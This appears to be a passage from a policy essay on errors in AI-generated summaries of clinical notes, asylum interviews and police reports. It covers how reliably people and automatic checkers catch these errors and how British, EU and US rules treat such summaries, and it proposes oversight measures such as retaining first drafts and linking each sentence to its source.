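Researchers who test AI summaries often ask people to label each one as faithful or unfaithful. By the usual definition, a single unsupported sentence makes the summary unfaithful. If each faithful sentence scores 1 and each unfaithful sentence scores 0, the summary's label should equal the lowest score. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people respond to the average instead. A three-sentence summary with one unfaithful sentence has a lowest score of 0 but an average of 0.67, so a reader who goes by the general impression may label it faithful.

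Five AI models judged every sentence in four collections of summaries, mostly of news. People had already labelled each summary as a whole. In two collections, the human labels matched the average of a summary's sentence scores better than the lowest score, whichever model did the judging. In the other two, this was true for three of the five models.

An error-prone AI judge could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm changes the minimum completely but the average only a little. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how often a judge could be wrong before the comparison became invalid. They had 492 sentences checked by hand, and all five models stayed under that limit.

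They also looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful even though all five models had flagged the same sentence. These made up 2 to 40 per cent of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the collection. An annotator reread 78 of the disputed sentences and found 61 unfaithful.

Nobody's treatment depended on these labels, and a doctor has more reason to be careful. But a doctor who signs a document is also judging it as a whole, and nineteen correct sentences can make a wrong one look trustworthy. The bias affects software too, because developers often rank automatic checkers by how well they agree with human labels. A checker can therefore rank highly by being as lenient as the people who did the labeling.

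### Where careful readers disagree

Sometimes two readers disagree because the text can be read in two ways. Ding and colleagues had two annotators label each of 2,044 sentences from AI summaries. One article described a chemical plant that a Chinese local government had moved after 2007 protests. The summary mentioned relocation "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The article supports this if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move.

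Fewer than 1 per cent of the sentences were ambiguous in this way. About 9 per cent needed outside knowledge to verify, as with Nicklaus's green jackets. A deployer can settle most of those cases by deciding whether its summaries may add outside knowledge.

Readers disagree much more about omissions. *OmitEHR* (2026) tests software that lists facts a hospital summary may have left out. Two clinicians independently judged the same 250 suggestions, ten for each of 25 AI-written summaries. At least one clinician considered 141 of the omissions clinically meaningful, but both did for only 71, about half.

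Fox and colleagues had similar trouble grading how serious an omission was. Two leading AI models agreed barely more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With written criteria, two models reached 0.66, but they were a different pair grading different facts. Two clinicians who applied the criteria to separate sets of errors matched the existing grades in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away.

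The same team compared 98 clinician-written notes from public research collections with their transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Much of this probably reflects a stricter standard than clinicians use, since a good short note leaves out a lot. Before holding a doctor responsible for an omission, a hospital should tell the doctor what a note has to contain.

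### How automatic checkers work

Software can check every sentence without getting tired, and it can do so before the doctor sees the draft. A typical faithfulness checker works in three steps:

1. It splits the restatement into claims. Some checkers treat each sentence as a claim, and others break sentences into single facts.
2. It finds the passage in the source record that bears on each claim. A model that can take in the whole record at once may do this without a separate search.
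3. It tests whether the passage implies the claim, which in the earlier notation means testing whether *D* ⊨ *s*. If the answer is no, or the score falls below a set threshold, it flags the claim.

A note might say, "The test showed demyelination, and the patient will return in six weeks." The checker splits this into two claims. It finds "null demyelination" in the record, which contradicts the first claim, so it flags that claim. It also finds that the doctor asked the patient to come back in six weeks, so it passes the second. If the patient had also mentioned a penicillin allergy that the note left out, the checker would have no claim about the allergy to test.

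Distortions can get through at each step. Suppose the record shows only that a patient stopped some tablets and that a rash cleared, but in the note the rash cleared *because* the patient stopped them. A checker that splits the sentence into those two facts will find both in the record and may never test the "because". A checker can also stop too early in the record, for instance where the clinician first suggested the thumb splint. And a checker that compares the note with the transcript can't detect a speech recognition error, because the two will match.

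Checking whether a document implies a sentence can fail when the sentence needs outside knowledge. When Ding and colleagues used general-purpose models as checkers, the models labelled most such sentences as supported by the document.

### How current checkers score

Ding and colleagues also measured how many unfaithful sentences various checkers found, and how many of the checkers' flags were right. They left out ambiguous sentences and those that needed outside knowledge.

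| Checker | Unfaithful sentences it found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with relevant web pages | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.7% | 68.1% |
| Lynx 70B, trained for this task | 38.7% | 54.2% |
| MiniCheck 7B, trained for this task | 25.7% | 55.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.3% | 90.1% |

The test may overstate GPT-5's performance. GPT-5 was one of the models used to find possible mistakes in the human labels, and it was given the web pages the annotators had consulted. However, the models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

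Checkers may be more useful for confirming that sentences are faithful than for identifying unfaithful ones. GPT-5 with web pages classed over 60 per cent of the text as explicitly supported, and fewer than 4 per cent of those sentences turned out to be unfaithful. A reviewer could skim those sentences and compare the rest with the source.

The share of correct flags would drop sharply in a clinic, where unfaithful sentences are rarer. About 15 per cent of the sentences in this test were unfaithful, ten times the rate that Asgari and colleagues found in clinical notes. The published scores imply that the best checker wrongly flagged about 4.8 per cent of the faithful sentences. At the clinical rate, it would raise about 11 correct flags and 47 false ones in every 1,000 sentences. That is roughly one false alarm per 20-sentence note, which a doctor could dismiss in seconds if the flag linked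 to the right passage. But about four in five flags would be wrong, and doctors who notice this may soon dismiss them all.

### Checking for what isn't there

Fox and colleagues built a test specifically for omissions. They corrected clinical notes to match a list of facts from the transcript, then removed one fact from some notes and added or altered something in others. An AI judge scored each faulty note and its intact version. A judge that guessed would have given the faulty note the lower score half the time.

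The researchers tried eight versions of the judge. When content had been added or altered, the judges ranked the intact note above the changed one in 79 to 94 per cent of cases, counting ties as half. When content had been omitted, they did so in only 50 to 63 per cent. A working clinic has no intact version to compare against, and the judges were close to useless when they saw a note on its own. The best of those that gave scores flagged 8.3 per cent of the notes with an omission and 6.5 per cent of the notes without one.

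Rewording the instructions or asking eight times instead of once made little difference. It did help to have the software list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appeared in the note. One version caught 24.6 per cent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of the sound ones. A cheaper version caught 36.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent.

Both methods failed when a fact was missing from one part of the note but still appeared in another. If a finding disappears from the examination section but the conclusion still refers to it, the software counts it as present. A doctor who later looks only at the examination section will read that nothing was wrong.

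The eight judges ran without step-by-step reasoning, which kept costs down but may have hurt their performance. A judge from Google's Gemini family, which could not run without reasoning, did better and caught about 20 per cent of the omissions with few false alarms. Fox's company, Composo, uses one of the tested judges in its service, so it had little commercial reason to make such judges look bad. The thresholds stopped working when the team moved from its test notes to notes from real scribes, and a hospital would have to recalibrate them for its own product.

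Software can still help a person look for omissions. In *OmitEHR*, the software made ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries. For 24 summaries, these included at least one that both clinicians considered meaningful, compared with 12 for a more conventional AI judge.

In *CARE*, coverage of omissions rose from 50.4 to 79.0 per cent when the clinicians had the software's flags. The higher figure includes every omission that either the clinician or the software marked, whether or not the clinician agreed with the flag. Counting only the clinicians' own marks, coverage rose to 60.3 per cent. That improvement could be chance, because there were only three readers, all of whom also helped to write the paper. Fewer than one in five of the software's flags pointed to a true omission, but the clinicians' own marks were no more precise.

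### How many notes still contain an error

A short calculation shows what these detection rates mean for the records that people sign. It uses the earlier formula for the chance that a document contains at least one error, and takes as *r* the rate of 1.47 per cent per sentence that Asgari and colleagues found. For a note of *n* = 20 sentences, the chance is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 1 − 0.9853²⁰ ≈ 26%

Now suppose that the reviewer catches 70 per cent of the errors. The chance that a sentence still contains one falls to 0.3 × 1.47 per cent, or about 0.44 per cent, and the share of notes with at least one remaining error is

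1 − (1 − 0.0044)²⁰ ≈ 8.5%

A surgery that produces 20,000 notes a year would file about 1,700 of them with an error. The 70 per cent is only an assumption, and the studies of doctors suggest both higher and lower figures.

| Errors the reviewer catches | Basis for the figure | Notes that still contain an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | No review | 26% |
| 27% | Wrong abbreviations in the children's emergency trial | 19% |
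| 33% | Faulty drafts in the patient-message experiment | 18% |
| 70% | Assumption | 8.5% |
| 82% | Unsupported additions in the children's emergency trial | 5% |

If a checker also found 72 per cent of the errors and the doctor acted on every correct flag, the 8.5 per cent would fall to about 2.4 per cent. This assumes that the doctor and the software miss different errors, but they may well miss the same ones, since both can overlook a plausible phrase.

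Both results assume that errors occur independently. The second also assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to catch each error. This assumption has a limited effect on the total, since 7.7 per cent of notes would still contain an error if the reviewer caught either every error in a note or none. It matters more for the kind of errors that remain after review, because these are mostly the ones that are hard to see.

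The value of *r* is uncertain because it comes from one older model and is at the bottom of the published range that *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* gives. Many of the errors were also minor. If only the 84 major ones are counted, about 12 per cent of notes would contain an error before review and 3.8 per cent after it.

Omissions are not part of *r*. If the 286 major omissions that Asgari and colleagues counted were scattered at random across their 450 notes, about 47 per cent of the notes would have at least one, and a reviewer who caught half of the omissions would still leave at least one in about 27 per cent. The largest improvement in that study came from changing the prompts, before any doctor reviewed a note. Across four successive versions for one type of note, major omissions in a set of 25 notes fell from 61 to none. No reviewer or checker in these studies did as well, which is a good argument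 for expecting developers to fix omissions at the source.

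## Where the rules treat a summary as a copy

Regulators can require developers to look for such errors, but only in products their rules cover. Those rules often classify software by what it does with information. Programs that diagnose an illness or recommend a decision attract close scrutiny, while those that only store, find or display records attract little because they leave the content alone. German courts protected search engines on similar grounds, though the Munich judges refused to extend that protection to a text that Google's own system had composed.

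A generated summary may recommend nothing, but unlike storage software, it replaces the record's wording and drops most of its content. A regulator who classes it with storage software exempts its developer from certain duties. The effect of that exemption depends on what those duties are and whether another rule imposes similar ones.

### NHS England's position in 2025

In April 2025 NHS England issued guidance that treated AI scribes as medical devices if they summarised speech. According to the guidance, quoted in HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025), products that only transcribed speech were "likely not medical devices", while those that used generative AI to summarise "likely would qualify as a medical device". The summarising products therefore had to register with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's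 device regulator.

In *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, Sinclair McAusland explained that an AI scribe is a medical device if people use its summaries for a medical purpose. Nearly every scribe would meet that test, since doctors use the scribes' notes to treat patients.

The Royal College of Physicians says that suppliers needed to register as Class I, the lowest-risk class of medical device, to join NHS England's list of scribe suppliers. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a survey of 118 scribes available to UK clinicians in November 2025, found only nine that explicitly claimed Class I status.

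*New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)*, by another law firm, Bristows, traces the confusion over the rules to an ambiguous February 2025 MHRA document on digital mental health products. It calls NHS England's reading of the law "contentious" and argues that the uncertainty delayed the adoption of AI in the NHS.

### The MHRA's guidance of July 2026

The MHRA rejected that reading on 29 July 2026. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe that only transcribes or summarises consultations for a clinician to review is not a medical device. NHS England removed its account of the law from its guidance. Neither body had changed the regulations, which date from 2002.

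The MHRA starts from the legal definition, under which software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The manufacturer's instructions, labelling and advertising establish that purpose. Software does not become a medical device just because it is used in a clinic or contains a particular technology. A product that writes up a consultation helps the doctor with paperwork, so the MHRA regards its purpose as administrative.

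According to the MHRA, software that solely reproduces "a paper document in digital format" has no medical purpose of its own, even if the document is a medical text that a doctor uses to diagnose a disease. The MHRA applies the same reasoning to software that summarises a meeting of clinical experts. The summary may help them decide what to do, but documenting a meeting is not in itself a medical purpose.

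This comparison shows only that clinical usefulness alone doesn't make something a medical device, which is sensible. But a digital reproduction contains every word of the paper, so a doctor who uses it is relying on whoever wrote the paper, while a doctor who uses a summary is also relying on the software's selection and phrasing.

The MHRA calls hallucination "a well-known behaviour" of generative AI, but its test doesn't depend on whether a summary is faithful. An AI scribe that reversed one test result in ten could have the same legal status as a perfect one if their makers described them in the same way.

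The guidance includes nine examples, of which these six are the most relevant here.

| The MHRA's example | Is it a medical device? |
|---|---|
| Example 2: summarises a consultation for the clinician to review | No |
| Example 3: turns a consultation into entries for medication or problem lists, for review | No |
| Example 5: drafts a discharge summary or letter from the consultation and the patient's record, for review | No |
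| Example 6: offers "generated insights" with suggested diagnoses alongside the summary | Yes |
| Example 7: summarises a consultation, and the manufacturer claims it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| Example 8: saves transcripts without review, then chooses and orders tests | Yes |

The MHRA describes the products in Examples 2 and 7 as identical in function. The product in Example 7 is a device only because its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". A company could therefore take its scribe out of device regulation by removing such a claim from its website.

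There is a reasonable case for this, because a company that promises better outcomes should have to prove them, and doctors who read the promise may trust the product more. Adding a disclaimer doesn't exempt a manufacturer. The product in Example 6 is still a device even though it warns users that its insights don't replace ordinary diagnosis. But if a patient's note loses the word "null", the harm is the same however the supplier advertised the product.

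The MHRA also states that unintended outputs "do not inherently introduce new intended purposes". The exempt products are supposed to add nothing to what the doctor and patient discussed, but if a product invents a referral, as some of the Ontario products did, that doesn't by itself make it a device. The MHRA expects manufacturers to design against such failures and to rely on warnings only as a last resort.

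Bristows points out that the MHRA has no jurisdiction over software that is not a device, so it is unclear how the agency could enforce that expectation. The firm suggests that the MHRA might treat a failure to restrict a product's behaviour as an implied medical claim, which would bring the product back under device law, but that position is not in the guidance.

### Whether summarising is only paperwork

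The Royal College of Physicians objects that AI scribes do more than record. They "identify, interpret and prioritise information", and so determine what is important enough to include. The College calls them "inference machines" and argues that when a summary informs a diagnosis, the software is providing "decision support in all but name".

This is a fair description of summarising. A doctor who reads that a patient has chest pain, but not that it comes on only after meals, may look for the wrong cause. It is weaker as an argument about the law, because a secretary who condenses a long dictation also decides what matters, and few people would call that diagnosis. The MHRA's test concerns what the manufacturer intends the product to do, and selecting information can serve an administrative purpose.

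The College's concern about responsibility is more persuasive. The College expects that when an AI scribe omits something or harms a patient, responsibility will fall more heavily on clinicians and trusts instead of being shared under device regulation. BMJ's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates similarly complain that the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. Doctors missed so many errors in experiments that this reliance is hard to justify.

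Supporters of the guidance value its clarity. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, said that NHS organisations, suppliers and clinicians had all asked which products counted as medical devices, according to HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies* (2026). They seem to have had good reason to ask, given the survey of 118 products.

techUK's *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) makes a broader case on behalf of the technology industry. Most scribes, it argues, do not diagnose, treat or make clinical decisions, and device status was only ever a cautious interim position. It considers it disproportionate to impose "identical requirements on an AI scribe and a diagnostic imaging algorithm". Trusts that want a registered device can still insist on one when they buy.

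Device law sets different requirements for diagnostic software and basic scribes. In Great Britain, software that allows direct diagnosis generally falls into Class IIa or higher, and an independent body must certify it. A basic scribe could have stayed in Class I, which doesn't require that certificate. techUK also describes the exemption as removing friction for innovations that "do not pose clinical risk", which is hard to reconcile with scribes that have swapped one drug for another.

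### What British scribes no longer have to do

The old requirement did not guarantee that anyone outside the company had tested a scribe's notes, because Class I devices need no independent certificate. The more important loss is of the manufacturer's duties after the sale. NHS England explains that a device's manufacturer must monitor it in use, investigate and correct problems, and report serious incidents to the MHRA, including events that might have led to death or a serious deterioration in health.

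These duties suit scribes because rare faults show up only when someone collects reports from many sites. The developer of an exempt scribe has no such duties under device law, though it may still learn of faults from its customers.

Other rules fill part of the gap in England. Two NHS clinical safety standards apply to digital products whether or not they are devices. DCB0129 requires the supplier to assess its product's safety, and DCB0160 requires the deployer to do the same for its own setting, with a list of hazards and a plan for monitoring them. NHS England tells deployers to collect their monitoring data independently of the supplier. Bristows believes a supplier that doesn't meet DCB0129 could lose its NHS customers. NHS England's guidance applies only to England, but the MHRA's exemption also covers Scotland and Wales.

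The supplier list offers less assurance than its official status might suggest. Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* describes the list as a register on which suppliers certify themselves and submit supporting evidence. NHS England makes only preliminary checks that the evidence is complete, and does not endorse any product.

On the day the guidance appeared, the two bodies also sent trusts a joint letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). It states that users "remain responsible for reviewing, validating and approving" a scribe's output before anyone relies on it for patient care. It also says boards should make sure that staff know the output may be inaccurate and that incident reporting is clear. Boards should also secure contracts that let them audit the product and respond to problems, including when the supplier updates its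 AI model.

A contract of this kind could give a large trust much of what device law would have provided, but a small surgery may not get one. Trusts can also report safety problems through local systems that feed a national NHS database, so in principle somebody could notice a fault across many sites. For that to happen, staff must recognise that the scribe made the error and report it. The exemption leaves the signer's duties unchanged, puts more responsibility on the deployer, and gives the regulator less power over the company that can fix the fault.

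### Why a summary is not lossless compression

EU guidance seems at first to exclude summaries from the lightly regulated group. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), made up of representatives of the member states, publishes non-binding advice on when software is a device. Its current *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025) places software outside device law if it does nothing more with data than storage, archiving, communication, simple search or lossless compression. The guidance defines lossless compression as a procedure "that allows the exact reconstruction of the original data".

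In mathematical terms, a compression method *C* is lossless if there is a method *R* that restores every record *x*:

*R*(*C*(*x*)) = *x*

A ZIP file meets this condition, but a summary can't, because different records can produce the same summary. Suppose two consultations are identical except that one patient mentions an allergy to penicillin. If the scribe leaves the allergy out, both consultations could yield the same note, and a reader couldn't tell from it which patient had the allergy. A summary can also add things, such as a referral nobody made, which makes summarising even less like storage.

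An AI scribe can lose information before the model starts to write. Experts quoted by the BMJ worry that scribes also compress the audio they record, discarding whatever the software treats as nonessential before it transcribes the rest.

If a scribe fails the lossless test, the manufacturer must still go through the MDCG's remaining steps to determine whether it is a medical device. These cover whether the software acts for the benefit of individual patients and whether it meets the legal definition of a device. A scribe plainly handles individual patients, but software that creates or modifies medical information is a device only if it does so for a medical purpose, and the manufacturer's stated intention again matters. The MDCG adds that the risk of harm, including from a malfunction, "is not a criterion" at this stage.

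The 2025 version of the MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* defines simple search more narrowly than the 2019 version. Simple search, such as finding a file by its label, remains exempt. A search that uses natural language processing no longer counts as simple if it contributes to a medical purpose. The MDCG has not made a comparable change for summaries.

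The EU classifies medical software more strictly than Great Britain does. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. The MDCG considers this rule generally applicable to all medical device software. A scribe that counted as a device would therefore probably need outside certification, since it could not easily qualify for Class I.

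According to Bristows, the EU has issued no definitive guidance on scribes, though a committee is rumoured to be considering a question from the Norwegian regulator. Northern Ireland follows EU device law, so a scribe that is exempt in England could count as a medical device there. Whatever the EU decides, the hospital still has to keep personal data accurate under the GDPR. Injured patients will also be able to claim under the new Product Liability Directive, whether or not the scribe is a device, but the directive compensates people after injuries that device law is supposed to prevent.

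### Paper charts in American device law

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 added a comparison with paper to American law. It excludes electronic patient records from the definition of a device if they store, transfer, convert or display "the equivalent of a paper medical chart". Among other conditions, health professionals must have created or reviewed the records, and the software must not be intended to interpret or analyse them for diagnosis or treatment. A note that a doctor has reviewed looks much like a page from a chart. Whether writing it involved interpretation is the same question that the Royal College of Physicians and the MHRA disagree about.

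The Act also excludes some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US device regulator, revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. One statutory condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation. For a summary, that would mean keeping the transcript or recording where the doctor could consult it. This would be a useful safeguard even for products that make no recommendations.

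Software that qualifies for an exclusion is exempt from the FDA's requirements for devices, including any review before sale and injury reporting. Doctors and hospitals remain liable for negligence. Congress also allowed the FDA to regulate excluded record-keeping or decision-support software if the agency finds that the software is reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health. This makes the American exclusion easier to correct than the British one, at least on paper, because evidence of harm can change a product's status even if its advertising stays the same.

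### "Neutral summaries" under the EU's AI Act

Outside medicine, the EU's AI Act sorts systems by the decisions they assist. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including helping officials examine asylum applications. Companies that provide high-risk systems must meet requirements on accuracy, risk and human oversight. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that meets any of four conditions, such as performing only "a preparatory task" before the assessment. Systems that profile people can't use the exemption.

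The Act's recitals give indexing and searching as examples of preparatory tasks, and require that their possible effect on the later assessment be very low. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, would also exempt a system that transcribes or translates asylum interviews or produces "neutral summaries for the file", as long as it doesn't advise on next steps or suggest outcomes.

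This is the clearest case of the neutral-copy assumption, and it conflicts with other parts of the same draft. Software that sorts documents into folders keeps its exemption only if it works "without ranking materials by importance or omitting any items". A summary necessarily omits items and treats some as more important than others. The Commission also gives general legal references as an example of preparatory material because they do not analyse the case at hand, whereas an interview summary is entirely about that case.

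The Commission limits the exemption. A system loses it by going beyond a neutral summary, which includes "introducing elements not contained in the applicant's statements", judging credibility or linking the statements to the law. The draft does not specify whether this refers to what the system actually does or only to what the provider intends. On the first reading, a model that sometimes fabricates facts would not qualify, and few models would. On the second, fabrications would not matter, much as unintended outputs don't change a scribe's status in Britain.

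It also doesn't mention omissions in this example. A summary that leaves out a police visit contains no additions or comments, so a provider could call it neutral, even if the applicant loses the case because of the omission. The Open Rights Group's barristers preferred an index partly for this reason.

The Commission's draft is stricter about human review. British ministers defended their asylum tool mainly by saying that a person decides every claim, and a clinician reviews the output in all of the MHRA's exempt examples. Under the draft, a provider has to show that the task itself is minor to exempt a system, and requiring a person to be involved is not enough. A provider also cannot gain an exemption by splitting an assistant into modules that look harmless separately but together influence the decision.

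Providers assess for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, but they must document their reasoning before release and enter the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, simplified the registration of exempt systems but kept these requirements. An asylum applicant's lawyer could therefore learn from the database that a summarising tool exists, which was difficult in Britain, but not how often the tool is wrong.

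The July amendment also postponed these duties for the uses in Annex III, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by product laws, which would include a scribe that needed outside certification as a medical device. In the meantime, data protection law and each country's rules on fair procedure provide most of the protection against a false summary.

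### When a summary becomes an official record

American records law instead depends on how officials use a document. Under the US National Archives' August 2026 guidance to federal agencies, *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, an AI output's status as a federal record depends on whether the agency relied on it in a decision, shared it, added it to its systems or otherwise used it for official business. Using an AI tool does not in itself create a federal record.

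An AI summary of a meeting is likely to be a federal record if it circulates among staff or serves as the official account, but probably not if one employee keeps it only to refresh their own memory. Judging a summary by its use is more realistic than judging it by the supplier's advertising. A summary that shapes a decision gets the same protection as any other document that does, and the agency can't destroy it without authority.

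But keeping a summary doesn't make it accurate, and the National Archives states that its guidance sets no policy on AI governance. The same rules may also let agencies destroy the evidence of an error. Agencies can destroy an "intermediary" record, one they used to create a later record, as soon as the later record exists. A transcript that an AI tool turned into official minutes and the tool's unedited draft could both qualify. If the agency destroyed both, it would have a properly preserved summary but nothing to check it against.

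A careful agency could still conclude that it needs the transcript, because it must document its decisions well enough for Congress to scrutinise them and to protect the rights of the people affected. Similarly, the National Archives suggests that an agency may decide staff must save the prompts they used to search its files for freedom of information requests. It leaves these judgements to each agency.

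The logs that might explain a changed detail are less protected. An AI system's log of prompts and outputs becomes a federal record if the agency captures and uses it, for instance in an investigation, but not merely because the system retains it. For the log behind a distorted summary to become a record, someone therefore has to suspect the error while the log still exists.

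## How oversight could adapt

People condensed, copied and translated official records long before software could, and courts and legislatures wrote rules for the resulting mistakes. Some of those rules would work for AI with little change.

### Older rules for people who restate records

Opinions of the US Supreme Court come with a syllabus, a summary that the Court's reporter of decisions writes for readers' convenience. The syllabus carries a notice that it is not part of the opinion, citing *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.* (1906). One side in that case had relied on the headnote to an earlier decision. The Court replied that a headnote gives only the reporter's understanding of a decision, and that the reporter had misread this one.

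Lawyers read the syllabus of a Supreme Court opinion, but they know the opinion prevails if the two differ. A ministry could adopt the same rule for AI summaries at almost no cost, by forbidding staff to cite a summary as evidence of what an applicant said. The rule works for the Supreme Court because anyone can read the full opinion and opposing lawyers have good reason to. If a clinic deletes the recording once the doctor signs the note, there is no fuller record left to correct the note against.

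Under a related American rule, Rule 1006 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can use a summary to prove the contents of bulky records but must let the other parties examine the originals. British asylum applicants, by contrast, receive the transcript but not the summary they would need to compare with it.

Credit agencies are a closer model for AI companies because they compile statements about millions of people from other organisations' records. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires them to follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". If someone disputes an entry, the agency must investigate, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete whatever it can't verify. A lender that refuses credit because of a report must tell the applicant and name the agency that supplied it. An agency with reasonable procedures is not liable for every error, so a similar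 duty for scribe companies would not require perfect notes.

The Act's limits would matter for AI too. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), TransUnion, a credit agency, had flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers because their names were similar. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them seek damages over the alerts, because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses, while the other alerts had stayed in its files. An American patient whose medical note contains a false diagnosis might face the same obstacle in federal court if nobody has read the note yet.

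Certified copies and translations rely on a named guarantor. US immigration rules, for example, require a full English translation of any foreign-language document, and the translator must certify that it is complete and accurate and that they are competent to translate. Because they certify completeness, translators answer for omissions as well as mistakes. But a translator has worked through every line of the original, whereas the signer of an AI summary may have read only the summary. Asking signers for the same certificate would be fair only if they had time to compare the two texts. That might be worth the time for a few documents with grave consequences, such as a summary that an official intends to use in refusing asylum.

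### Keeping the source and the first draft

California has gone furthest in requiring agencies to keep evidence of changes. Its law on AI-written police reports took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Aleshire & Wynder's *SB 524*. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*, each report must name the AI program and disclose its use, and the officer must sign to verify that the facts are true and correct. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on. Like the Supreme Court's syllabus, the draft has no authority of its own, because the law does not treat it as the officer's statement.

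Before the law, Axon's Draft One discarded its drafts by design. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) quotes an Axon product manager who said the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. Another Axon employee argued that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every version either. EFF replies that those versions all come from one person, while an AI-assisted report combines the work of the company's software with the officer's. The reply is convincing because the purpose of keeping the draft is to find out whether the software or the officer introduced an error.

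*AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes an error from an Australian trial of Draft One on an old case. The software's draft stated that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but on the footage the woman said there were "no threats or anything like that". The officer who reviewed the draft caught the mistake. If the same sentence appeared in a signed report, the footage would show that it was false, and the first draft would show whether the software wrote it or the officer added it. Keeping the first draft therefore protects an honest officer and makes it harder for a dishonest one to blame the AI.

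The law also appears to have changed the product. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* announced a feature for retaining original drafts from December 2025 and attributed it to new legislation. The feature is off by default and available only in the United States, so agencies elsewhere may still lose their drafts.

An earlier version of the bill in LegiPlex, a legislative database, would have required agencies to keep every draft. An analysis by the California Legislature (2025) notes that amendments narrowed the audit trail before the bill passed. Losing the intermediate drafts matters little, because the first draft and the final report show what the software wrote and what the officer changed. The bigger problem is that the bill requires agencies to identify the footage but not to keep it for as long as the report. Once the footage is gone, reviewers can still use the draft to tell who wrote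 a sentence, but they can't check whether the sentence matches the footage.

The law covers AI that works from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, but it may not cover an officer who types notes into a public chatbot.

Text costs little to store, but recordings are a greater burden, especially in medicine. Patients may not want a hospital to keep audio of their consultations for years, and a leak would be serious. A hospital could keep the audio long enough for the patient to read the note and complain, and keep the transcript and draft for longer. Keeping these records would not prevent an error unless somebody compared them with the note. The more modest advice from State Records of South Australia is that agencies need proper records to work out "when, where and why" something went wrong.

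### Linking each sentence to its source

A reviewer is more likely to compare a sentence with its source if the software can show the relevant passage immediately. The model can cite the passage as it writes, or a separate program can search the transcript afterwards. Either method can pick the wrong passage, such as one where a clinician suggests a thumb splint that they later reject.

Home Office caseworkers asked for links of this kind, so there is some demand. Building the links is probably little work compared with using them. If a doctor needs ten seconds to open a link and read the passage, checking all 20 sentences in a note would take over three minutes, or an hour and 40 minutes for thirty notes. Checking only the five sentences about drugs and plans in each would take 25 minutes in total, which is a realistic compromise.

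The main objection to linking each summary sentence to the transcript is that the links don't reveal omissions. Software could also highlight transcript passages that no summary sentence refers to. For a short consultation, this might help a doctor spot an allergy missing from the summary. For a 50-page asylum interview, most of the transcript would probably be highlighted, and the caseworker would again have to read all of it.

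### Copying critical details word for word

For some details, the safest course is to have the program, not the model, supply the wording. The program can copy a dose or a laboratory result from the stored record into the note, as the Taiwanese hospital did with vital signs. It can also search a judgment for any quotation attributed to that judgment, and leave out the quotation if there is no match. If the lawyer supplies the judgment, this search would catch most false quotations, but it would not detect genuine quotations that are misleading out of context.

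Negations are harder to protect. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes a Carnegie Mellon University project that produced such an error. In the input, an assault victim had not gone to a medical facility, and no reason was given. In the resulting report, the victim had *refused* to go. Both versions contain a negative, so a program that only looked for a missing "not" would not have caught the change. It could matter in court, where a lawyer might suggest that someone who refused treatment was not badly hurt.

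Quoting the whole phrase would have avoided both this change and the false threat in the Australian draft. The note would read less smoothly, but that seems a minor drawback in a document that people use as evidence. Copying also preserves mistakes in the transcript, which is a more serious problem. If speech recognition turns Cetraben into cetirizine, copying the wrong name exactly may make readers trust it more. Drug names from a recording therefore need a further check, for instance against the patient's prescriptions, and someone must decide what to do when the two differ.

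### Minimum scores and better tests

A buyer can also refuse products that perform badly. When the Auditor General of Ontario asked Supply Ontario to give accuracy, bias and security more weight, the agency replied that its mandatory and technical criteria together were already enough. It agreed to set the minimum scores the auditor wanted, but cited only security and privacy as the reason. An AI scribe that names the wrong drug could therefore still win approval unless the agency also sets a minimum score for accuracy.

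A threshold is only as good as the test behind it. Suppose a product makes a serious error in one note out of ten. If its errors are independent, its chance of getting through Ontario's two recordings without a serious error is

0.9² = 81%

The buyer would need 29 recordings to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such error.

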